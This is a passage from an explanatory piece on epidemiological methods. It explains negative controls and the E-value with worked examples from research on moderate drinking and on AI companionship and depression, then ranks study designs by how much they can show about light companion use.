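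The negative control has to share the confounders of the real outcome. Hay fever would be a poor choice because busy, sociable people probably get it as often as anyone else, so finding no link with AI use would be little evidence against confounding. Even a good negative control can miss a confounder that arose recently, such as a divorce in the past year.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

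However careful the design, an unmeasured factor may remain. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the minimum strength that such a factor would need in order to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, divide 1 by it first. The relative risk of 0.86 for moderate drinkers becomes 1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16, and the E-value is:

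1.16 + √(1.16 × 0.16) ≈ 1.6

A factor that is 1.6 times as common among non-drinkers as among moderate drinkers, and makes death 1.6 times as likely, could explain the whole dip. Neither ratio is large, and in the British heart study, ex-drinkers were 1.6 times as likely as drinkers to have three or more diagnoses (14.5% against 9.0%).

But if people with three or more diagnoses died 1.6 times as often as everyone else, those percentages would raise the ex-drinkers' death rate by only about 3%, not 16%. A factor of the minimum strength explains the whole dip only if it is very common, for example if all non-drinkers and 62.5% of moderate drinkers have it. A rarer factor has to be stronger or act together with others. A result with a low E-value is therefore fragile, but not necessarily wrong.

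The formula also works roughly for differences in SD units, once they are converted to risk ratios with e^(0.91 × difference). In the large survey by Perlis and colleagues, people who used AI every day scored 0.16 SD higher for depression than people who never used it. That converts to a risk ratio of 1.16, so the E-value is again about 1.6. Earlier depression is an obvious candidate for a confounder, since the survey couldn't adjust for it and its link to present depression is surely much stronger than a risk ratio of 1.6.

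### Which designs say most about moderate use

Yang and colleagues argue that no single design can settle whether moderate drinking lowers mortality, and that researchers should combine designs with different biases. The same goes for AI companionship, but some designs can say much more than others about moderate use. From most to least informative, they are:

1. An emulated trial of new users who keep to a daily limit. This is the only design here that directly compares light use with none among people who were not using AI for company. Perlis and colleagues have emulated a trial of frequent AI use in general, but nobody appears to have done so for light companionship use.
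2. Natural experiments that open up access or limit it. A staggered launch would show the effect of being able to start, though people would still choose their own dose. A daily cap would show whether heavy users benefit from cutting down.
3. Comparisons of people with themselves, if the study catches enough of them starting to use a companion. Otherwise they mostly show what happens when existing users chat a little more or less.
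4. Sibling comparisons. They need many pairs in which one sibling uses a companion lightly and the other not at all, and such pairs may be hard to find.
5. Bans, shutdowns and withdrawn features. They show what losing a companion does to people who are attached to it, and would bear on moderate use only if researchers knew how much each person had used it before.
6. Matched comparisons of forum users, like the Reddit study. Without any measure of dose, they can't distinguish ten minutes a day from five hours.
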